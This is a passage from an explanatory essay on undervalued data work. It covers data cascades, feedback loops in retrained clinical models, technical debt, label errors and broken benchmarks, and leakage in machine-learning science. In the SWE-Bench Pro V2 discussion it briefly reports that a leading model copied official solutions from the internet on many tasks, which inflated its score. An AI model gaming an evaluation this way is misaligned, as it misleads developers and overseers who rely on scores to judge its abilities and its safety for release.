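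Diaz-Rodriguez proposes a different standard: researchers would earn credit for ideas. An idea is a claim about how learning systems work, what structure they can exploit or how to evaluate them. It must predict a visible pattern in real models, and the researcher then designs an experiment to look for that pattern. Many leaderboard gains would earn less credit under this standard, because a higher score often doesn't show what caused the improvement. ImageNet would do well, at least in hindsight, because the 2012 contest supported Li's hypothesis that a program needs to see a great many varied examples before it can recognise objects. But a reviewer applying the standard in 2009 would have seen a hypothesis whose predicted effect had not yet appeared.

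The proposal would do less for routine maintenance, such as correcting labels, replacing broken links and answering users' questions. This work involves few new ideas, but thousands of papers may depend on it. If 15,000 papers rely on one dataset, a mistake in it matters more than a mistake in almost any of those papers. That dependence is a reason to pay and credit maintainers, even if the defenders are right about which work is more original.

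### What happens as models become standard?

Yao expects the balance to shift. Combining training on huge amounts of text with reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning now works across many tasks. As an illustration rather than a measurement, a new method for one task may bring a 5% gain, while the next general model brings 30% without targeting that task. Researchers should then gain more from working out what to test than from inventing another method. This reasoning follows from the first two explanations. If everybody uses much the same model, differences in score must come from something else, often the data, and a new method no longer has the advantage of being more general than everything around it.

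Fixed tests are losing some of their value too. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares short, text-only, easily graded questions obsolete because models now do so well on them. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed useful for unusually long. Harder tests will need longer tasks or answers that are difficult to grade. Building them takes more skill, which should raise the standing of benchmark makers. In industry, money has already moved towards training environments. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* by Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's view that benchmark gains reflect billions of dollars as well as scale and clever ideas.

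If the division of labour is the main cause, the change will be more uneven. Lawyers and doctors who write tasks for AI companies already have professional status, so their part of data work may gain respect while people in Nairobi who outline cars in images see no difference. If education is the main cause, the gap will close slowly even after the courses change, because today's reviewers learned from the old ones.

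If data work gets less credit because it is invisible, model work could lose credit too. A model that everyone uses becomes infrastructure, and people may take its maintenance for granted, as they do with datasets. The gap in credit would then narrow without data work gaining any. If the belief in scale is what holds careful data work back, standard models alone won't change that. Researchers would have to find that adding more data no longer improved results, or that checking the data improved them more.

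## How does neglected data turn into failure later on?

When a team skimps on its data, the model usually still trains normally and gets a good test score. It may start giving wrong answers years later, when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital changes a form, and by then few people connect the errors with a shortcut somebody took during data collection.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) named this pattern a data cascade in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They define it as compounding events that begin with a problem in the data, cause harm at later stages and leave technical debt, which is the extra work later created by shortcuts taken while building a system.

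### What 53 practitioners reported

Between May and July 2020 the researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses where a mistake can hurt someone, such as detecting cancer, assessing loans or predicting landslides. Twenty-three worked in India or mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly Nigeria. More than half were at start-ups, and 19 worked on health. Each interview took about 75 minutes and covered where the data came from, how participants judged its quality and what happened when it was poor.

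Ninety-two percent of participants described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more. The researchers sorted the cascades by cause. The shares for each cause overlap because one participant could report several.

| Cause of the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
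| Missing domain expertise | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

American participants mostly started from existing data, such as satellite images and public datasets. Most of those in India and Africa had to collect their own with the help of clinics, farmers or patrols, so they had more partners they could have conflicts with. But the regional groups are small. The 57.1% of African participants who faced conflicting rewards were eight people, and the 12.5% of American participants were two.

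The physical world caused the most trouble because developers trained their models on clean data and then used them in dirty places. For example, some models for detecting eye disease were trained on spotless photographs and failed when specks of dust appeared on the images. Two participants who worked on road safety in India said that the slightest camera movement in bad weather could stop their system from detecting traffic violations. Another explained that a drop of oil or water can blur a medical image enough for a model to mistake the blur for cancer. These cascades were the slowest to appear, taking up to two or three years, and almost always surfaced after release. A few teams guarded against them by adding noisy images to the training data.

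Some failures began earlier, when developers without expertise in the field decided which records to discard or what counted as a correct label. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After patrollers told them the predicted locations were wrong, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Following the model could have drawn already stretched patrols to the wrong areas and left others open to poachers. The patrollers could have pointed out the missing attacks at the start, but teams mostly asked domain experts to collect data or to help once a model was performing badly. Sometimes even an expert can't repair the labels. A participant in credit assessment estimated that 10 to 15% of insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong, and nobody could go back and correct them.

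The people who collect data often gain nothing from doing it well. An American conservation researcher needed a GPS position every five minutes, but the collectors often forgot to reset their app, so it recorded one every hour and the data was useless for the model. A community health worker in India told a start-up founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month no matter how good the data was. In a few projects, field workers made up data. Higher pay did not always help, since large payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind. One Indian researcher got better data by showing field partners live indicators of its quality.

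A robotics team in the United States lost four months of medical data because of poor documentation. Some background information was missing, and collaborators had changed the format without understanding what it was for. Two participants in aquaculture, by contrast, planned their documentation beforehand and took plenty of field notes because they had a rare chance to record in Nordic waters. When they later had to diagnose a fault in the data, they saved a large part of the dataset because they had noted the time of a lunch break.

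### Prestige, and the teams that avoided trouble

The title of the study is a quotation from a participant who worked on healthcare in India. Others agreed that working on models was the way to advance their careers. Papers about models brought citations, which helped people compete for jobs and research residencies, while improvements to data were hard to track and went unrewarded. Clients made this worse because they expected "magic" from AI but were reluctant to pay for careful data collection and labelling, so some teams worked on raising the model's score for the client's demonstration. Participants also said their courses had not prepared them to build a dataset.

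Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that undervaluing data work leads to cascades. The interviews make this believable, but lack of money would explain many of the same failures. A start-up that can't afford an ophthalmologist will have poor labels however much it values labelling.

The teams with the fewest cascades checked their work at each step and ran their models often. They worked closely with field partners and subject experts, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. These habits probably help, and most are standard practice in software engineering. But the researchers acknowledge that avoiding cascades also depended on money, time, stable regulations and having experts nearby. A team with these advantages would find the habits easier to keep and might have had fewer problems anyway.

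The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who described a cascade, not the share of AI projects that go wrong. Most interviewees had worked in AI for several years. If each project had a 40% chance of a cascade and each person had worked on five, the chance that a person had seen at least one would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The real risk per project could be higher or lower, and we can't determine it from the study.

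The researchers recruited people in high-stakes fields, many through personal contacts and referrals, and asked them directly about data problems. They had no comparison group, such as developers of shopping apps, and did not count failures caused by poor model design, some of which participants may have blamed on the data. Pandemic travel limits kept the researchers from watching anyone work, so they relied on what participants remembered and chose to tell them. Two researchers developed the categories and the whole group refined them, but they did not calculate how well separate coders agreed. The study is therefore much better evidence of how cascades happen than of how often they happen.

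### Why the test score stays high

A cascade can go unnoticed for years because the test set usually comes from the same collection as the training data. If the collectors took only clean, well-lit photographs of eyes, the test set contains no other kind.

*Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) distinguishes goodness of fit, which is how well a model matches its data, from goodness of data, which is how well the data match the world. Accuracy on a test set measures only the fit. The paper divides goodness of data into fidelity, meaning how accurately and fully the data represent something, and validity, meaning how well they explain it. Neither has a standard score. The poaching model, for example, could have predicted every held-out attack correctly and still have been useless in places where nobody had recorded the attacks.

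The cost of this is easy to work out for an invented screening program. On clean photographs it catches 95% of patients who have the disease, and on dusty ones it catches 60%. The developers tested it on clean photographs, so they report 95%. In the clinics, 20% of photographs are dusty. Out of every 1,000 patients with the disease:

| | Patients with the disease | Share missed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
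| Clean photograph | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Dusty photograph | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |

The program would have missed 50 with clean lenses, but it now misses 120. Its test score is still 95% because the test set has not changed.

The staff are unlikely to notice. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a month and 50 of them have the disease. With clean photographs the program finds 47 or 48, and with the dust it finds 44. The number of sick patients already varies by about seven from month to month, so a drop of three or four looks like chance. The patients it misses go home believing they are healthy, and their sight may take years to get worse.

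The overall figure can also hide a much worse problem at one site. If all the dusty photographs come from one of five clinics, that clinic misses 40% of its cases while the other four miss 5%. Practitioners interviewed for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) described models that did well on average but far worse for particular groups. Fixing them meant collecting more data or redesigning the model's inputs, which was hard to justify against a deadline. One engineer said that when the business wants a model live, fixing it becomes "a negotiation rather than a quality decision".

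*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns that tests on held-out data from the same source as the training data nearly always overstate how well a model will do in practice. It says a model should at least be tested on new patients in a new setting. For the screening program, this would mean using photographs from the clinics themselves, labeled by specialists who had examined the patients directly. A specialist who saw only the dusty photograph might miss the same lesion as the program, and the test would count the program's miss as a correct answer.

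### Retraining on the clinic's own records

Suppose the developers hear about the dust and decide to retrain the program on the clinics' records, whose photographs include the dust. The labels in those records depend on what the clinics found out. An eye doctor examines only the people the program flags, so the records correct its false alarms, but each case it misses is recorded as a healthy eye.

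The dusty photographs have the least accurate labels. Among patients with the disease, 80 of the 200 dusty photographs (40%) are labeled "healthy", compared with 40 of the 800 clean ones (5%). If 5% of all patients have the disease, 4.75% of clean photographs will be labeled as diseased, but only 3% of dusty ones. Dust is unrelated to the disease, but in these records it predicts a "healthy" label. Training will tend to make the program less confident that a dusty photograph shows disease, so with the same threshold it will flag fewer dusty photographs than before.

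If the retrained program catches only half of the dusty cases, it misses 140 patients per 1,000 instead of 120. When the developers then score it against the next year's records, it gets 100% of the known cases, because those records include only the cases it caught.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated a similar loop using real intensive care records and models that predicted which patients would die within 48 hours. They assumed that a false alarm could come true, because doctors who believe a patient is dying may switch from treatment to comfort care. They turned false alarms into recorded deaths and retrained the models year after year. The models got worse at predicting the true outcomes, while their scores against the recorded outcomes seemed stable or even improved. Adam and colleagues state that the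 same results hold if missed cases corrupt the labels, as they do in the eye clinics.

Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, where it runs but staff don't see its predictions. Such a trial can't reveal the loop, because predictions that nobody sees don't affect the records. Adam and colleagues found ways to slow the damage, including simpler models and a threshold that produced fewer false alarms. Most of their simulations covered the worst case, in which every false alarm was recorded as a death. When they let some false alarms pass without changing the record, the models deteriorated less.

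Feedback loops can also make a good model look bad. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat the patient in time and the shock never comes, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Retraining on those records could make the program stop warning about the kind of patient it had helped. In the paper's opposite example, a program gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, just under the 10% that doctors require before offering a machine that does the work of the lungs. The patients die without the machine, and after retraining the program gives similar patients a 0% chance.

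Evidence from a working hospital suggests that the harm can build slowly. CHARTwatch, a model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has warned staff about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied 100 consecutive alerts to see how often they changed the patient's outcome, then used the results to simulate retraining. Each round of retraining lowered the model's score by less than 2%, but the losses added up. The effect was probably small because few alerts changed the outcome. In the simulation closest to what they observed, alerts saved about one in ten of the patients who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. Leaving out patients who had an alert but came to no harm seemed to reduce the damage. This remedy suits a program whose warnings prevent harm, but it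 would not help the eye clinics, where the wrong labels belong to people who never had an alert.

Whether bias keeps growing in a feedback loop also depends on how the model chooses its answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a model on its past output can make it more useful while amplifying its biases, and that the bias stays limited if the output has roughly the same mix of answers as the data. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of blurred photograph show disease. A program that always gives the likelier answer labels all of them healthy, so the next dataset shows no disease in that group. A program that labeled a random 30% of them diseased would preserve the proportion but misdiagnose many patients. No clinic would accept random diagnoses, so the finding helps explain the problem in medicine but doesn't provide a practical solution.

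### Technical debt

Engineers at Google had described several of these mechanisms before anyone called them cascades. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They took the idea of technical debt from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shortcuts in software to borrowing money. Like a loan, a shortcut can be sensible, but it carries interest in the form of extra work on every later change.

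All software builds up technical debt, but machine learning adds a kind that is harder to see because the system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. When a programmer deletes code that another program needs, standard tools can usually catch the mistake before release. Sculley and colleagues found that such tools were much rarer for data. They give the example of a company that changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, feeds both the old and new numbers to its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still relies on for some products.

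Even correcting an error in the data can do harm if a model was trained on data containing that error. Suppose a laboratory's machine reads blood sugar 10% too high, and a model trained on its readings learns to flag patients above 110, which is a true level of 100. If the laboratory repairs the machine without telling the model's developers, the model will start to miss patients whose true level is between 100 and 110. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of such an input until someone has tested the new version, but the copy goes out of date, and both versions need maintenance.

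Debt also builds up when other teams start using a model's output without telling anyone. If the clinics' booking system used the eye program's scores to decide who gets an early appointment, a change in the program's threshold would rearrange the waiting list. Two systems can also affect each other without a direct connection. On a shopping page, one model may choose the products and another the reviews. When the product model improves, people click on different reviews, and those clicks become training data for the review model.

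Sculley and colleagues suggest checking a model by comparing how often it predicts an outcome with how often that outcome happens. This works well for advertising, where the company learns within minutes whether someone clicked. It would fail in the eye clinics because their records contain only the cases the program caught, so the two rates would match no matter how many patients it missed.

Sculley and colleagues reported their experience at one company and did not measure how common or costly these problems were. Later work supports parts of their account. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists unannounced changes by the owners of a data source as a recurring cause of failure, and notes that the symptom usually appears several steps away from the cause. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation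 that had not been retrained or adjusted. All four performed worse than they had before release. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late inputs than with changes in the patients.

Kopanitsa's study was observational, so the missing inputs may not have caused the decline. They are still a useful warning sign, because a computer can count blank fields the same day, while the outcomes needed to check a prediction arrive late. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, usually declined first. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will fall ill. If 30 do, the model may still rank patients in the right order, but it understates their risk.

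Organisations make these failures harder to trace by dividing the data among teams. In 2025, Wang and Groth interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union, most of them in finance, auditing and other regulated work. One said that the teams supplying data "don't always know what actually matters for the model". Another said that by the time data arrived, "no one really knows who validated what". One engineer's team mapped where its data came from only after something had gone wrong. Participants described data quality work as necessary but rarely planned or rewarded, much as those in the 2020 interviews had. The sample is small and the interviewers asked about difficulties, so the study shares some of the earlier one's weaknesses.

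The comparison with debt also suggests when a shortcut is reasonable. A start-up that doesn't know whether anyone wants its product may be right to launch with rough data and fix it later. The shortcut becomes a problem when nobody fixes the data, or when the consequences fall on someone else. In the eye clinics, the developers saved the cost of collecting dusty photographs, and as a result disease went unnoticed in 70 more patients per 1,000.

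### When models make the data

Models now produce much of the data that other models learn from, which adds new places for a cascade to start. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, held from April to June of that year. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. The others worked in telecoms, industrial automation, data services and the development of large general-purpose models.

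One engineer's team labelled road markings in laser scans. Its checking script could not detect misplaced markings, and there were too many scans to check by hand. So the team trained a model on the labels and ran it on all the data to find scans where the model's predictions differed sharply from the labels. Annotators then relabelled those scans.

Reviewing the labels a model disagrees with finds careless slips but misses misunderstandings that annotators share. Suppose 100,000 labels include 2,000 slips and 1,000 errors from annotators who misread an instruction in the same way. The model disagrees with most of the slips because they don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. But it has learned the misreading, so it agrees with those 1,000 labels. The team corrects the slips it finds and wrongly concludes that few errors remain.

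Participants disagreed about synthetic data. One explained that when a model generates examples from a few real ones, the new examples cluster around the originals. The dataset gets bigger but still contains little information about borderline cases, which are difficult for a model. Another trusted computer-generated depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, because the real sensors were unreliable. Both can be right, because synthetic data help when someone already knows the correct answer and can compute it, as with the distance to a wall in a simulated street. They help much less when people need real examples to learn something that nobody knows yet.

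The usual quality checks can also miss model collapse. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of models, each trained on medical notes written by the one before. In notes about glaucoma, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, which would count as an improvement on a standard measure of variety. But much of the growth was irrelevant text, and the terms doctors use to tell types of glaucoma apart fell by 78.5%. Across the experiments, the rate at which models gave false reassurance about serious disease tripled to 40%. This was a harsh test, because each new model saw no human-written notes. Mixing in real data and filtering out poor text preserved much more of the variety.

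AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, also depend on the documents they look up and the notes they save for later. A wrong note can affect everything the agent does afterwards. One participant in Gopinath and colleagues' study described a coding agent that began responding strangely because its memory had become corrupted. It recovered after someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Checking the training data would not have helped, because the fault was in what the agent had saved after training. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth, and nobody seemed to be responsible for maintaining it. Bad memory is easier to delete than a bad set of labels, but only if someone thinks to check it.

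Tracing a fault back to the data has become harder too. In older self-driving systems, separate programs recognised objects, planned a route and controlled the car, so engineers could check each one. Some newer systems use a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. When one of these cars does something wrong, engineers have to experiment to find out whether the cause was the image, the training data or something inside the network. Each team may be able to vouch for its own part, but participants said nobody was responsible for the whole chain.

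Gopinath and colleagues recruited mainly through their own networks, and one of them did all the coding, so their findings may not apply elsewhere. Still, their participants described similar problems in mature organisations with established data practices, which suggests that neglect isn't the only cause of cascades. Giving data work more respect would probably prevent many of them, but some happen because it is hard to know what a dataset lacks.

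A product owner who analysed car crashes explained that cars record their own accidents, but the worst crashes destroy the recording equipment. A team can study 10,000 crashes without realising that it is missing the most serious 10%, which by the product owner's estimate account for 95% of fatal accidents. Because every record in the dataset may be accurate, more careful labelling would not reveal the gap, and neither would a test set drawn from the same cars. The team would have to compare its records with another source, such as police reports.

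## How much harm has poor data been shown to do?

Interviews can show how data problems cause harm, but measuring the harm requires evidence that other people can check. Wrong answers in test sets are the best-measured problem because anyone can recheck the answers. There is less evidence on flawed scientific papers and very little reliable evidence on failed projects.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

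Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they used models to find labels that were likely to be wrong. For each dataset, a model predicted labels for examples it had not trained on. The researchers used these predictions to estimate how often annotators confused each pair of categories, since a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". They then flagged as many examples as they expected to find errors, choosing those where the model scored another label furthest above the given one. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample of the flagged examples. The researchers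 counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

About half of the flagged labels were wrong. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of doodles, and averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. In the ImageNet photographs that researchers commonly use for testing, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or almost 6%.

This method misses errors that the model shares with the annotators. When experts checked a random sample of ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, which would put the total share of problem labels at around 20%. But in most of these cases (9.1% of the unflagged pictures), the original label was right and so was another one, for example because the picture showed two objects. Neither label fitted in 3.7%, and only 3.2% clearly should have had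 the other label.

When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models barely changed. It changed drastically only when they scored the models on the mislabelled pictures alone. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

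That is plausible, but this subset exaggerates the effect. An answer can't match both the old label and the new one, so a model that scores well on the old labels will tend to score badly on the new ones, and vice versa. The researchers had also found the suspect pictures with ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18. A picture was more likely to be in the subset if ResNet-50 preferred a different label, which gave that family of networks an advantage on the new labels. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to 2nd. On the test set as a whole, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of pictures like those in the subset rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

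### When wrong labels change the ranking

Suppose every question in a test has two possible answers, and a share e of the labels has flipped at random. A model with true accuracy a gets a mark when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a fraction e = 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are flipped at random, a model that is truly 98% accurate scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2% on average, and one that is truly 96% accurate scores 91.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. Random flips multiply every gap by 1 − 2e, so the better model still scores higher on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. On a small test set, the worse model can still score higher by chance if the gap is narrow.

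By the same formula, wrong labels matter more as models improve. The 98% model is marked wrong on 6.8% of the questions. On 4.9% of the questions, the model was right and the label was wrong, so 72% of its apparent mistakes are label errors. For a model that is truly 60% accurate, the figure is about 7%.

Labeling errors that follow a pattern can make the worse of two models score higher. Suppose a test set has 1,000 retinal photographs, and the graders have mistaken dust for disease in 50 of them. Model A never makes that mistake but gets 20 other photographs wrong. Model B makes the graders' mistake on 40 of the 50 and gets everything else right. Model A is more accurate, at 98% to Model B's 96%, but when scored against the graders' labels, Model A gets 93% and Model B gets 99%.

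| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs it really gets right | 980 | 960 |
| Marks on the 950 correctly labelled photographs | 930 | 950 |
| Marks on the 50 mislabelled photographs | 0 | 40 |
| Test score | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Model A makes half as many mistakes and still scores six points lower. This example is deliberately extreme, but *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found a real model that matches wrong labels unusually often. The study collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. On a sound question, stronger models agree with the official answer more often than weaker ones do. If they agree less often, the official answer is probably wrong. Other strong models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong label, but a mistake that all these models share would look like a fault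 in the label.

One model in the study was a highly ranked reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, so some of its high score came from matching mistakes. Its developers had trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may have included the benchmark's own questions. They may also have tuned it to do well on that benchmark.

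Land and Bikel also found that wrong labels spread, because benchmark makers often reuse questions from older datasets without rechecking them. Errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappear in later benchmarks this way. Some older datasets have had errors for decades. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of German bank records, public since 1994, whose documentation mixes up or misdescribes the codes for eight variables. For example, it lists people who rented their homes as owners. A statistician published a corrected version in 2019. The mix-up does not affect a model's accuracy, because the model uses only the codes. But anyone who relied on the original documentation to study whether a model treats renters fairly was studying the wrong group.

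Correcting a benchmark often changes models' scores much more than their ranking. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) rechecked models' answers that had been marked wrong on benchmarks of questions about images. On one benchmark, 28% to 48% of each model's "errors" were acceptable answers, and counting them as correct raised the scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. Across all the benchmarks it examined, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks, but it compared only four models, which left little room for the ranking to change.

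### Faulty questions in hard exams

Estimates of how many language-model benchmark questions are faulty vary widely. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% are faulty in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *Jais 3* (2026) reports an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The removal rate was 0.6% in a set of questions about culture and 18.2% in a set of medical questions. For about half of the removed questions, at least two of the three judges attributed the fault to the official answer.

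Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists, needed far more repair. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 668 questions as written, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The revisions fixed faulty explanations and notation as well as wrong answers, so these counts don't show how many official answers were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. Hard exams probably have more errors because few people can check them.

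The largest corrections come from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had professors and graduate researchers review questions in their own fields from six benchmarks. They sorted each apparent mistake into a real error by the model, an error by the grading program, or a fault in the question or official solution. On the three benchmarks built from existing exercises, only four of the 152 cases they reviewed were real errors by the model. In one problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the official answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no marks.

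The table shows the scores of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
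| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of these gains are more convincing than others. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the audit and 91 afterwards. Its percentage rose because the reviewers removed 86 questions, most of which it had failed. They had also reviewed only questions that the same model had got wrong on every attempt in an earlier run. This selection pushes the corrected score up, because a faulty question stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the faulty solution. The scores of the other two leading models in the study rose by 24 and 29 points on the same questions, so selection for one model's failures can't explain the whole increase.

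CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and other dense matter, is a fairer test because the reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grading method before and after repairing 29 of them. The score still rose by 26 points. Grading mattered most on CritPt. After the reviewers had derived their own solutions and changed the grading method, but before they had repaired any wording, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they checked. The published score of 32.3% badly understated the model's ability.

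### Coding tests that fail in both directions

Benchmarks for coding agents have a different weakness. In SWE-bench, the best-known family, a model reads a description of a bug in a real software project and changes the code to fix it. Hidden tests then grade the fix. The project's programmers wrote most of those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other good fixes or accept bad ones.

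OpenAI had helped to create a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, for which three experts reviewed each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of the company's models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had serious faults, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Some of the solutions were also in models' training data. Given a few words from one task, a model could reproduce the official fix. This leakage can raise a model's score while overly strict tests lower it.

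Other audits looked for wrong fixes that pass a benchmark's existing tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and found that 92 of 584 passing fixes in SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively by having language models write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. In one task, 25 wrong fixes had passed because the original test used only text passwords. They failed when the password was a number.

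The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 fixes by the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The top five had been only 2.4 points apart, so even a modest correction could have changed their order. Language models wrote the new tests, and some may reject good fixes, although Yu and colleagues tried to remove such tests. When they ran the tests from *UTBoost* on the same leaderboard, the leading agent lost only one point. The estimated damage therefore depends heavily on how thorough the audit is.

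When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Its automated review found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired 391 of the tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the benchmark, but many of the repairs concerned the grading software and did not necessarily change any result. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 tasks that audits by AI agents had flagged, about two hours per task. When a task's instructions were rewritten, a second engineer who had never seen the task solved it from the new text. One group of 27 tasks whose instructions were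 rewritten included 18 that every system tested had failed before the repairs. All five systems tested solved one previously unsolved task once its instructions said to drop ".app" from an application's name.

The best system now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so almost none of the apparent difficulty remains. Newer models account for part of the change, and the study does not separate their effect from that of the repairs. The study also found errors that had inflated models' scores. One leading model had copied the official solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and when the researchers blocked access to the site, it still solved only 237 of them.

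Benchmarks that test whether agents can make software run faster give unstable measurements. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) ran the official improvements for 740 tasks on four types of cloud computer. In one benchmark, the official improvement met the benchmark's rules on every run for 411 of 498 tasks. In another, it did so for only 11 of 140, because many improvements hardly changed the running time. An agent could therefore match the official solution in that benchmark and still fail.

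These errors could cause harm, because OpenAI uses such benchmarks when it decides whether a model is safe to release. A benchmark that understates what a model can do could lead a company to release it with too few precautions. But these audits measure misinformation about models, and none of them measures harm to people or traces a bad release decision to a faulty score.

### Leakage in published science

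Data leakage has misled researchers in many fields that use machine learning. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews in which specialists had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, each reviewing work in their own field. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

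The list shows that leakage is widespread, but not what share of all machine learning papers have it. Kapoor and Narayanan could count only fields that someone had reviewed for leakage, and reviewers are more likely to look where they already suspect a problem. The true number of affected papers is almost certainly higher than 648, since most fields have had no such review.

The size of the damage also varies. In the retinal scans discussed earlier, leakage added between five and thirty points to a model's accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. In one case, researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data contained hints about the test answers. After Kapoor and Narayanan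 corrected the leakage errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

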